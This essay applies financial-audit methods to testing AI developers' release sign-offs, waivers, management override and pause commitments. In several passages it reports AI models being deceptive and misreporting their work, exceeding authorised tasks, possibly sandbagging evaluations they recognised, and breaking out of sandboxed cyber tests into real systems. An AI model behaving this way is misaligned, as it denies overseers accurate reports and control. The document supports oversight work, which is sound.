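Financial auditors have the same difficulty with management review controls, in which a senior person or group judges information instead of following a fixed rule. In a typical one, a finance director compares each month's expenses with the budget and asks about anything odd. The most detailed advice on testing these controls is in the PCAOB's Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11, *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013). The alert is staff guidance on the existing standard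 and creates no new rules. It warns that checking whether somebody signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control works.

### Precision

An auditor needs to know a review's precision, meaning the smallest problem it would reliably catch. If a finance director looks only at total expenses and asks about differences above $500,000, she will miss a $200,000 error however carefully she reads. In a financial audit, the review has to be precise enough to catch, in time, an error that would materially distort the accounts. The equivalent for a safety sign-off is an error that would change the decision to release.

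The PCAOB staff list six factors that affect precision. All six carry over to a safety committee.

| Factor | A less precise sign-off | A more precise sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Members hear the evaluators' explanation of a surprising score | Members block the release until somebody resolves the surprise |
| Level of detail | One overall risk rating | A score for each dangerous ability |
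| Consistency | The committee meets when a team asks for a meeting | It reviews every release, with the same kinds of papers |
| Link to the danger | General measures of how well the model behaves | Tests of the specific danger |
| Predictable expectations | No expected score | A range forecast before the test, based on earlier models |
| Criteria for asking questions | Only scores above the threshold | Any score within 10 points of the threshold |

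Predictable expectations are the hardest of these to achieve in AI safety. A company can usually predict this year's electricity bill from last year's, but developers build new models to do things the old ones could not. The PCAOB staff acknowledge that comparing results with forecasts may not be precise enough for complex or unpredictable accounts, and that the company may need other controls as well. The same will often apply to a safety committee's review of a new model.

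### What inspectors found auditors doing wrong

The alert followed three years of poor inspection results. The 2010 inspections covered 309 audits by eight large firms. In 46 of these audits (15 per cent), inspectors found that the firm had given its opinion on the company's controls without enough evidence. In 39 of the 46, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. Inspectors found less serious faults in the control work of another 16 per cent of the audits.

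These figures cover every kind of fault, and the PCAOB does not say how many involved management reviews. But insufficient testing of such reviews was among the faults its inspectors cited most often, and several of the others could easily recur in a safety audit:

- Some firms relied heavily on senior managers' reviews without asking whether those reviews would catch the errors that mattered.
- Some did not test the reports that the reviewers had used, including the queries that had extracted the data.
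- One audit team tested highly subjective controls three to six months before the year end, then only asked whether anything had changed.
- Some used the work of the company's internal auditors in areas that needed a lot of judgement, where the PCAOB allows little or no reliance on it.

A safety auditor should therefore test the sign-offs personally, even if the developer has the internal checking team that the White House accord calls for. A committee that loses its only biologist is no longer the same control, so the auditor should test sign-offs from both before and after such a change.

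### Testing one sign-off

Testing a sign-off properly may take a day or two, so it belongs with the deeper tests that the auditor reserves for selected releases. The May release at the example developer shows how such a test works.

The auditor starts with the papers that the members actually received, taken from the document system, because the final report may differ from the draft they read. For the May release, this was a 90-page evaluation report. After checking some of its figures against the raw outputs, the auditor compares its list of tests with the evaluation plan, so that a missing test shows up. (Rerunning the evaluation is a separate and more expensive job.)

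Next, the auditor asks each member separately what result would have led them to refuse to sign off. One member names a score, another says she would have followed the head of evaluations, and a third can't think of any such result. These answers suggest that the committee had no shared limit. A limit written down before the results came in would be much better evidence than answers given afterwards.

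If the committee has written criteria, the auditor can apply them to the same papers. The PCAOB staff describe a similar test, in which the auditor repeats a manager's comparison of expenses with forecasts and sees whether the same differences stand out. Suppose the example developer's committee has a rule to question any score within 10 points of a threshold. The auditor finds four such scores in the report, but the minutes and messages record questions about only two.

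The auditor then traces each question to its answer. On 13 May, a member asked in the committee's chat whether the model had been able to use the web during the cybersecurity test. An evaluator promised to check. The committee approved the release on 14 May, and the evaluator replied on 20 May, two days after customers had gained access. This is a design weakness in control 2 rather than a deviation from it, because the control as written does not require members to have their answers before they approve. The company could fix it by having the registry reject sign-offs while a question is open.

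Reading time is a crude measure of review, but it is easy to check. At 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, the 90-page report would take about two hours and 25 minutes to read. The access log shows that two of the five members had it open for more than an hour, one had it open for six minutes, and two never opened it. The committee's meeting lasted 25 minutes and covered three releases. The members may have had good reasons, such as having helped to plan the tests or having read a printed copy. The auditor should ask before drawing a conclusion, and should remember that a member may have had the report open without reading it.

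Finally, the auditor reads the committee's past refusals and conditions. The example developer's committee refused three requests during the year and attached conditions to 11 approvals. If the evaluators recommended all three refusals, this shows that the committee takes advice, but not that it would notice something the evaluators missed. For each condition, such as a limit of 200 users, the auditor checks the server logs to see whether the team complied. A committee with no refusals may still be reviewing requests critically, since teams may withdraw weak requests before the meeting. The auditor can look for withdrawn requests in the registry.

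### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Public evidence of a refusal is rare, but OpenAI provided some in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorized tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

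Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", a tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI therefore held back a more capable product shortly before its planned launch, which is good evidence that its review can block a release. An auditor would learn more from the record of this decision than from the records of many approvals.

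The case provides much less evidence about precision. According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. Without knowing the tests, the scores and the limits, outsiders cannot tell whether the review caught a small problem or a glaring one. The comparison with the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, doesn't settle this either. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as a significant step forward in alignment, so a model could fall short of it and still be better than older models that OpenAI had released.

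The press accounts also leave open who made the decision and whether a written rule required it. The decision concerned the public release, so it does not show whether anyone reviewed the model before OpenAI's own staff or agents used it.

In November, OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, according to the system card, both models leave obstacles out of descriptions of their work more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and that OpenAI is investigating the cause. This sounds like a milder form of one of the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's approval of the release may well have been right, since the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

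An auditor would compare the scores, the limits and the people who decided in the files for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A refusal and an approval over similar faults would help to locate the limit that the reviewers actually apply. In September, OpenAI planned to investigate what had made GPT-6.1 Astra worse, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The file for GPT-6.2 Astra should show whether the reviewers knew the cause when they approved that model.

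### Planting errors

All of these tests examine traces that a review leaves. A stronger test is to give the reviewers papers with known errors and count how many of the errors they find.

Medical journals have tested their own reviewers by planting flaws in papers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ had already accepted, and received 221 reviews. On average, the reviewers commented on two of the eight. Asking them to sign their reports made no significant difference.

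Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial of whether training helps, reported in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* They sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training had only a slight effect. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, which is worrying for anyone who relies on approvals.

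A safety committee might do better than journal reviewers because its members are paid, can question the evaluators and can ask for the raw data, or it might do worse because a launch date is approaching and colleagues are waiting for its decision. The journals' figures may therefore not apply to AI developers, but they are a good reason to test sign-offs.

At the example developer, an expert working for the auditor writes reports on two fictitious fine-tuned models and plants four errors in each report. Both reports give a score of 18 per cent on a cybersecurity test for which the capability threshold is 30 per cent. Each error lowers the reported score by a known number of points, and the papers contain enough information to detect all eight.

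| Planted error | Points hidden | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| The results belong to an older version | 24 | Yes |
| A table and the text give different scores | 20 | Yes |
| Safeguards were on, so refusals counted as failures | 18 | No |
| The model had one attempt per task instead of ten | 15 | No |
| Crashed runs counted as failures | 14 | No |
| The number of tasks does not match the plan | 8 | Yes |
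| The model had half the usual time | 6 | No |
| The grading software rejected some correct answers | 4 | No |

The committee found 3 of the 8, or 38 per cent. With so few errors, the true detection rate is uncertain, and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 76 per cent. But the test can still rule out a good review. If the committee normally caught 80 per cent of such errors, the chance of its finding three or fewer would be

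0.2^8 + 8(0.8)(0.2^7) + 28(0.8^2)(0.2^6) + 56(0.8^3)(0.2^5) = 0.010

or about 1 per cent. This treats the errors as equally hard to find, which they plainly are not.

The sizes of the errors matter more than the total. A model that scores 18 per cent is 12 points below the threshold, so any error that understates the score by 12 points or more would change the decision. Five of the errors were that large, and the committee missed three of them, the largest of which was 18 points. The company therefore can't rely on this review to protect a 12-point margin. The committee noticed when one page contradicted another, but it did not ask how the evaluators had run the test.

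The company could respond by having an evaluator from another team check the test methods before the committee meets. The PCAOB staff suggest a similar combination for a complicated tax calculation, where a senior person reviews the whole and separate controls cover its key parts. The company might argue instead that its monitoring would catch a dangerous model after release. Under the PCAOB standard, a control can compensate for a weak one only if it is precise enough itself, so the auditor would need to test the monitoring too.

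Somebody outside the committee must know which reports contain planted errors and stop those reports from leading to a real approval or staying in the files. The members should know that a test will happen during the year but not when. The auditor should also include some reports without errors, because a committee that objects to everything would catch every planted error without being able to tell sound reports from flawed ones.

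### A second set of reviewers

The auditor can also give the same papers to independent experts, without telling them what the committee decided, and compare their decisions with the committee's. Suppose one outside expert reads the papers for 30 of the example developer's requests: the three that the committee refused and 27 chosen at random from those it approved.

| | Expert approves | Expert refuses |
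|---|---|---|
| Committee approved | 24 | 3 |
| Committee refused | 1 | 2 |

They agree on 26 of the 30, or 87 per cent. That sounds high, but two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the papers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The committee approved 90 per cent of the requests and the expert 83 per cent, so they would agree by chance on 0.90 × 0.83 + 0.10 × 0.17, or 77 per cent. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or 0.43, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

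Agreement of 0.43 is high by the standards of journal peer review. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies and found an average kappa of 0.17. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same 166 papers, and the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

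The three requests that the committee approved and the expert would have refused deserve more attention than the kappa. The expert may have spotted a problem the committee missed, or may just be more cautious, so the auditor should ask both the expert and the committee for their reasons.

Testers can also use the expert's comments to estimate how many problems both the expert and the committee missed. Suppose that, for one release, the committee noted six real problems and the expert noted five, with three in common. If the two worked independently and every problem was equally easy to spot, the total would be about 6 × 5 / 3, or 10. They found eight between them, which leaves about two that neither noticed. In practice, both tend to notice the obvious problems, so the number missed is probably higher.

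Outside opinions already differ on released models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi, some of OpenAI's biological tests showed a slight decline, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both improvements and declines. Different tests can easily give different results, but an auditor would look in the release file for evidence that someone investigated the disagreement before the sign-off.

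Two experts can agree on a wrong decision. They may share a blind spot if they trained in the same laboratory, and in a field this small the second expert may be a former colleague of the first.

### Can an auditor judge an expert?

An auditor is not competent to say whether a virologist has judged a biological risk correctly, and hiring another virologist only produces a second opinion. An auditor who overruled the committee's experts would also be making the company's decision for it.

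But an auditor can test precision without replacing the expert's view. In the example, the committee itself chose to question scores within 10 points of a threshold, and the auditor only had to check whether it had done so. An expert has to write the planted errors, but once the committee agrees which of them should have stopped a release, anyone can count how many it noticed. The auditor can then report how often the committee misses errors large enough to change its own decisions, without judging where the threshold should be.

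Testers cannot check sign-offs against threats that nobody has thought of, because they have no expected result to compare with and no error to plant. Before researchers began to check whether models can tell when they are being tested, a committee could have found every planted error and still approved a model that had deliberately done badly in its evaluations. It is still hard to tell whether a model has done this. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in some biological tests, because OpenAI's system card reports more signs that the model recognised evaluations, but he has no proof.

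An auditor can check only whether the committee's process allows for threats that no one has defined. Members should be able to refuse a release for a reason that is not in the written criteria, and the auditor can look for cases in which a member did so. The reported reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its conduct, so a committee that looked only at capability thresholds might have approved it. The audit report should name the dangers for which the auditor measured the review's precision and state that the review's precision for any others is unknown.

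## Waivers, late approvals and management override

Nine of the example developer's 57 releases reached users before a sign-off or without one. Waivers cover two of them, and the other seven are deviations. The auditor now needs to know who decided to go ahead in each case.

| | What happens | Example | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The person named in the rules approves an exception in writing beforehand | An officer lets 50 staff use a model while one test finishes | Records no deviation, but tests the waiver |
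| Unrecorded exception | Staff skip the control and nobody with authority decides | An engineer loads a version on the internal service without knowing that it needs a sign-off | Records a deviation and looks for gaps in training or design |
| Management override | A senior person sets the control aside outside the authorised route | A vice-president tells the engineer to go ahead and get the approval on Monday | Records a deviation and rechecks other controls that this person can influence |

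A waiver signed after first access doesn't count, because the access it was meant to authorise has already happened. A waiver can hide a management override if a senior person orders the officer to sign it.

### Why auditors always test for override

Financial auditors look for override even at companies they trust. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the standard on fraud, explains that managers are uniquely placed to commit fraud because they can alter records and direct employees, while the controls still appear to work. The auditor must therefore test for override whatever they believe about the managers' honesty. There are three compulsory tests, and each has a rough equivalent in a safety audit:

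- Financial auditors examine unusual entries in the accounts, such as those made by people who don't normally make them. A safety auditor looks for sign-offs that somebody outside the committee entered.
- They compare last year's estimates with what happened, to see whether managers lean in one direction. A safety auditor compares the forecasts in old waivers ("the last test will finish by Friday") with the actual dates.
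- They ask for the business reason behind significant unusual transactions. A safety auditor asks why a release took an unusual route, and who wanted it to.

This standard defines fraud as an intentional misstatement, but an executive may override a safety control in the sincere belief that the model is harmless and the committee is being slow. The auditor can record the deviation without establishing a motive.

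### Testing the waiver register

The auditor checks each waiver for authority, reason, expiry and report to the board. The example developer has two.

| Check | February waiver | June waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The named officer signed two days before access | The named officer signed three hours before access |
| Reason | A hardware fault had delayed one of nine tests | A rival was about to launch a similar model |
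| Expiry | After 10 days; the sign-off came on day 6 | None; the sign-off came on day 31 |
| Report to the board | At the next meeting, with the reason | At the next meeting, as one line in an annex |

Both waivers comply with control 4, which requires the officer's signature before access, a reason and a report to the board. But the June waiver shows two weaknesses in the control's design: it does not limit the reasons the officer may accept, and it does not require an expiry date. As a result, staff used an unapproved model for a month without breaching the control. The company should list the acceptable reasons and make every waiver expire after a fixed number of days.

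The auditor should also ask the officer which requests she has refused, and whether she reports to anyone who made them. If the officer's bonus depends on the head of products, her signature is weak evidence that she was free to say no.

### Exceptions that nobody registered

A register lists only the exceptions that somebody chose to record. To find the others, the auditor starts from the serving records and compares the time of first access with the time of each sign-off. Financial auditors often get the equivalent step wrong. The law firm King & Spalding, summarising a January 2025 PCAOB staff publication, reports that common failings included not checking whether the list of accounting entries was complete and not testing any of the entries that met the auditors' own criteria for fraud.

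The comparison at the example developer produced seven deviations. The auditor follows up each one by asking the people involved about it and reading their messages.

- One late sign-off was for a version that staff began using on the internal service 11 days early. The team thought that only customer launches needed approval. The four unlogged internal deployments have the same cause. These are five unrecorded exceptions.
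- The other late sign-off was for a version that a customer received on a Friday evening. A vice-president had written to the partnerships team, "Go ahead, the chair will sign on Monday", and she did. This is management override, even though the committee approved the model three days later.
- The unlogged early access for a customer remains unexplained. The partnerships manager says that the same vice-president agreed to it by phone, and he says he doesn't remember the call. The auditor reports both accounts.

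Better training and a gate on the internal servers would probably prevent the first five, but neither would stop a vice-president whom the staff feel obliged to obey.

Companies sometimes find such exceptions themselves. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that its evaluators had replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy named for testing autonomy. On one reading, the policy had to be updated before the tasks were changed. Anthropic considered the new tests stronger and the risk minimal, and it may well be right, but a short waiver written beforehand would have settled whether the change was allowed.

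### Patterns by launch date, product and approver

The auditor then checks all nine exceptions, including the two with waivers, for clusters. Only one officer at the example developer can approve waivers, so the auditor groups the releases by the executive who requested them rather than by approver.

| Group | Releases in the group | Exceptions expected by chance | Exceptions found | Chance of finding that many or more |
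|---|---|---|---|---|
| First access in the week before an announced launch | 12 | 1.9 | 6 | 0.2 per cent |
| Requested by the same vice-president | 14 | 2.2 | 5 | 3 per cent |
| Versions of the coding product | 20 | 3.2 | 5 | 15 per cent |

The last column assumes that the nine exceptions fell at random among the 57 releases. For launch dates, with C(n, k) standing for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance is the sum of

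C(12, k) × C(45, 9 − k) / C(57, 9)

for k from 6 to 9, or about 1 in 650. The cluster before launches is therefore very unlikely to be an accident, whereas the coding product's share could easily be one. The result for the vice-president is harder to read. An auditor who tries 30 groupings should expect about one to reach 3 per cent by chance, so this is a reason to ask questions and no more than that.

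### Asking about pressure

Override leaves fewer traces than a mistake because a senior person can give an instruction orally. The PCAOB expects auditors to ask the people who process accounting entries about inappropriate or unusual activity, and notes that even honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure.

A safety auditor would put similar questions privately to release engineers, evaluators and the committee's secretary, and would choose whom to see without asking their managers. The auditor could ask:

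- Has anybody asked you to let a version through before its sign-off?
- Has anybody asked you to enter an approval for someone else, or to put a different date on one?
- Which release would you have delayed if it had been up to you?
- What happened to the last person who delayed one?

The answers are leads that need checking, because the PCAOB warns that reports of fraud can be mistaken or can come from people with motives of their own.

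The company's reporting channel is another source. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a route for informal questions about possible violations. An auditor could read the reports, check that each led to an investigation, and compare them with the exceptions found in the logs. If the logs showed seven deviations and staff had reported none, that would suggest that staff either did not recognise the breaches or did not trust the channel.

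An auditor who finds evidence that a senior manager overrode a control should take it to the board, not to that manager's colleagues. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor reports fraud involving senior management directly to the board's audit committee before issuing the audit report. At an AI developer, the natural recipient is the board's safety committee.

### When waivers become routine

Two waivers in a year are not a concern. Suppose instead that the officer had signed 20, all valid, and that the other 37 releases had timely sign-offs. The deviation rate would be zero because nobody had broken the rules, but the control would have lapsed, since the committee would have approved only 65 per cent of releases before anyone used them.

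In 1985, after finding damage to seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets, NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches. The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster found that the booster project's manager then waived the constraint for every flight until a seal failed in January 1986, killing the crew of seven. The manager had the authority to sign each waiver, and each safe flight probably made the next waiver easier to sign.

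An auditor should therefore report the share of releases with a timely sign-off next to the deviation rate. At the example developer these are 84 per cent (48 of 57) and 12 per cent. Renewals also matter, because a 14-day waiver renewed four times leaves a model in use for ten weeks without approval.

Frequent waivers can have an innocent explanation. If most are for small changes to models the committee has already approved, the rule is too broad, and the company should amend its framework openly. If most are granted because evaluations are unfinished, the company has too few evaluators or too many launches. The company can agree in advance that a third waiver for the same reason within a year sends the control back to the board for redesign. It should set this limit while waivers are few, because people will be reluctant to adopt one they have already passed.

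### GPT-4 in India and GPT-4o

In a June 2024 New York Times article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 that used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said the two companies' joint safety board had not approved the test. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, nobody told OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had gone ahead without approval.

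On these accounts, the test was an exception without a waiver. They do not show who decided to go ahead or whether that person knew approval was needed, so it is unclear whether this was management override. The model ran on a partner's service, so the developer's own server logs might not have shown the first access. A developer that shares models early should secure a contractual right to its partner's logs. The first official answer was wrong, perhaps because the spokesman had been misinformed, so an auditor who relied on inquiry would have accepted it.

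Approval records may not show that testing was rushed. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a hurried week in May 2024. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. On this account nobody skipped an approval, so neither the register nor the timestamps would show a problem.

An auditor would have to compare the evaluation plan with the work done, checking how many days the evaluators requested and received, which tests they shortened, and who agreed to that. A senior person who makes the evaluators drop a required test to meet a launch date is overriding the control. Fixing the date in advance is not override in itself, since nearly every company does so.

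Complaints about hurried testing continued into 2025, and the evidence since then is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed several safety practices in August 2026, and the next month it did not launch GPT-6.1 Astra as planned because of test results. This one case shows that management can put the tests first, but it is little evidence about the releases that went ahead on time.

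### Clauses tied to competitors' conduct

The example developer's June waiver gave a rival's launch as its reason. Some published frameworks make competitors' behaviour a formal consideration.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company attached four conditions to this clause. Fortune reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in 2026, so an auditor should check whether a newer version has replaced the clause.

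| Condition | What an auditor can test | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the risk landscape has changed | A dated analysis names the rival's system and comes before any change | Whether the rival's safeguards are really not comparable |
| Acknowledge the adjustment publicly | The statement exists, and its date against the date of the change | How much detail is enough |
| Assess that overall risk does not meaningfully increase | The assessment exists, and somebody accountable approved it | What counts as "meaningfully" |
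| Keep safeguards more protective than the rival's | A written comparison lists both sets of safeguards | How to weigh different safeguards against each other |

The four conditions do not specify who decides, so the auditor should ask for the decision record and check that the signatory had authority under the rest of the framework. The auditor should also look for undisclosed use of the clause by comparing the safeguards the framework requires for each model with those in place at release. A shortfall that was not publicly acknowledged is a deviation, regardless of what competitors were doing.

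Anthropic approaches the matter from the other side. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the earlier policy required set safeguards at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will delay development or deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

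- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the duty ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument themselves. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

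Without clear or strong evidence, neither duty applies. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgement, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The policy does not specifically require a record when Anthropic decides that a situation has not arisen, so an auditor who finds nothing on file can't tell whether anyone considered the evidence. A short dated note with each Risk Report, recording who considered the two situations and what evidence they had, would make the clause testable.

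If the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk already posed by other companies plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need explicit approval of the Risk Report from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the report must compare competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected the conclusion.

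An auditor can easily check the approvals, but whether the comparison with competitors played a "major role" is harder to judge. One method is to delete every sentence about competitors from the report's argument and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the comparison played a major role and both bodies should have approved the report.

Whether a developer should take its rivals into account is a policy question that auditors have no special competence to settle. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. One objection is that every developer can make the same argument about the others, and then nobody stops. An auditor can make the argument easier to judge by reporting how often a company relied on its competitors' conduct, who approved it, and what the company would otherwise have had to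 do.

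## Testing pause and escalation commitments that have not been used

When a test result crosses a capability threshold, control 5 at the example developer gives the head of evaluations 48 hours to raise a warning and the named officer the same 48 hours to halt access. The company has no record of either action in the audit year. Control 5 therefore looks like a dormant control, which is one that left no record of operation because its trigger did not occur in the period.

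Auditors of service providers often find controls that were never used during the audit period. For example, a payroll company may promise to tell its customers about any data breach within 72 hours, then go a year without a breach. In a SOC 2 report, the auditor would normally describe the control and state that they could not test its operation because nothing in the period called for it. The conclusion on operating effectiveness does not cover that control, but a reader who skims the results for exceptions will find none and may assume that the control passed.

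A year with no recorded use is slight evidence that a control doesn't work. Suppose the auditor thinks control 5 is as likely to be broken as to work, and that there was a 20 per cent chance of a crossing during the year. A broken control always leaves an empty record, while a working one leaves an empty record 80 per cent of the time. After an empty year, the chance that the control works falls from 50 per cent to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44 per cent. That drop is too small to justify recording a failure, but an empty record doesn't justify a pass either. For a control this important, the auditor should write "did not operate" in the opinion and not only in an annex.

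### Looking for missed triggers

Before calling the control dormant, the auditor has to check that no result crossed a threshold unnoticed. At the example developer, the auditor extracts every dangerous-capability test result from the experiment tracker, including those from crashed and discarded runs, and asks the outside evaluators for their own copies. All 57 released versions have results, although the five unlogged releases were tested after people had started using them. The highest score on the cybersecurity test is 24 per cent, below the threshold of 30 per cent.

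The auditor can therefore report that no crossing was recorded, but not that none occurred. An error that understated the score by six points would hide a crossing, and the safety committee missed a planted error three times that size.

The auditor should search alerts separately, especially those that staff closed as false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The auditor should reopen a random selection of closed alerts and have someone other than the original reviewer judge them again.

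A missed trigger can go unnoticed for months. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. OpenAI also had warning signs weeks before that attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

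Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were involved. An auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4 per cent chance of picking any of the six. Software therefore has to search all the transcripts, and people can read the ones it flags.

### Substitutes for a real trigger

If the search finds nothing, the auditor can test the control in four other ways, which give increasingly strong evidence.

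The test that takes the least work is a design review. The usual weakness in promises to pause is that nobody knows who decides. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 frameworks they scored do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. The example developer's control 5 does name an officer, but the auditor finds two other gaps. The control halts access to a model but lets its training continue, and it does not say who may restart access or on what conditions.

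Next, the auditor tests readiness by checking that the people, authority and technical means to stop a model exist today. The auditor asks for the officer's written authority and finds that she can halt a model without the chief executive's consent. But she has no deputy, and in March she spent 11 hours on a flight without a connection. The auditor then watches engineers cut off access to a dummy model. This takes four minutes on the public servers. It takes two hours on the internal service, which has no off switch, because the engineers have to delete files and restart machines. Both times are well within the deadline, although two hours could be a long time if the model were attacking something.

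In a table-top exercise, the people responsible talk through an invented case. For example, the auditor tells them that at four o'clock on a Friday, a model with 200 customers has scored 33 per cent on the cybersecurity test. The head of evaluations says she would rerun the test before telling anyone. The officer says she would wait for the safety committee, which has no role in control 5. In two hours, the auditor has found two misunderstandings that the documents did not reveal. But the exercise is still a form of inquiry, because the participants only describe what they would do and have nothing to lose by sounding decisive.

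The strongest substitute is an unannounced drill. With the agreement of the chief executive and one board member, the auditor plants a false score of 41 per cent in the results for a harmless version that 30 employees use, then records when each person acts and when access ends. At the example developer, the evaluator on duty assumes the score is a grading software error and reruns the test twice. She warns the officer 51 hours after the first result, and the officer halts access an hour later, after the company's deadline has passed.

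This is good evidence that the control would be late in a real case, though it is not a deviation, because no real model crossed the threshold. The cause is that the evaluator either did not know or did not believe that the 48 hours start at the first result.

Staff who have been through several drills may assume that a real threshold crossing is another drill, so the company should tell them to treat every result as real until someone announces otherwise. After each drill, the auditor must remove the false score and keep a dated record of having planted it, so that nobody later mistakes it for evidence of a dangerous model.

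### How engineers test standby equipment

Nuclear and chemical plants depend on equipment that may wait years for its first real use, such as emergency generators and shutdown valves. A fault can develop while the equipment is idle and go unnoticed until the next test. Engineers therefore calculate the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the equipment is broken when it is needed.

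Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate of λ a year and a test every T years finds and repairs them all. Shortly after a test, the chance of a hidden fault is close to zero. It grows to about λT just before the next test, so the average over the interval is about

λT / 2

This approximation works when λT is small. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT), which the table applies to a halt procedure. A hidden fault might be an officer who has left without a successor, an expired access right or a new server that the off switch does not cover.

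| Hidden faults | Yearly drill | Quarterly drill | Monthly drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 9 per cent | 2 per cent | 1 per cent |
| One a year | 37 per cent | 12 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Two a year | 57 per cent | 21 per cent | 8 per cent |

The lowest grade in IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, requires fewer than one failure in ten demands. A halt procedure that breaks once a year would need drills more often than quarterly to meet even that requirement. Nobody has published fault rates for halt procedures, but AI developers often reorganise teams and rebuild servers, so the bottom two rows are probably more realistic than the top one.

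Plants also know the problem of tests that stop short of the real thing. Closing a shutdown valve completely would stop production, so operators often move it only part of the way, which proves that it isn't stuck but not that it would seal. A drill that ends when the officer gives the order has the same weakness, because nobody finds out whether access would really have stopped. Suppose faults arise once every five years, the quarterly drills can detect 70 per cent of them, and the company tests the rest only once every three years. The average probability of failure is then

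(0.7 × 0.2 × 0.25 / 2) + (0.3 × 0.2 × 3 / 2) = 0.11

or 11 per cent, against 2 per cent if every drill were complete. More than four-fifths of it comes from the part that the drills leave out. The company should therefore cut off a real model now and then, choosing one with few users.

### How little a few drills prove

The formula for clean samples of releases also works for drills. After three drills without a failure, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the control's failure rate is no higher than 63 per cent, because a control that failed that often would still pass all three about one time in 20. After ten drills without a failure, the limit is 26 per cent.

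To show that a control works at least 90 per cent of the time, the company needs 29 drills without a failure. At one a month, that takes nearly two and a half years. By then many of the staff will have changed, and the early drills will provide little evidence about how the current staff would perform. The drills would also not be independent, because staff would learn from each one.

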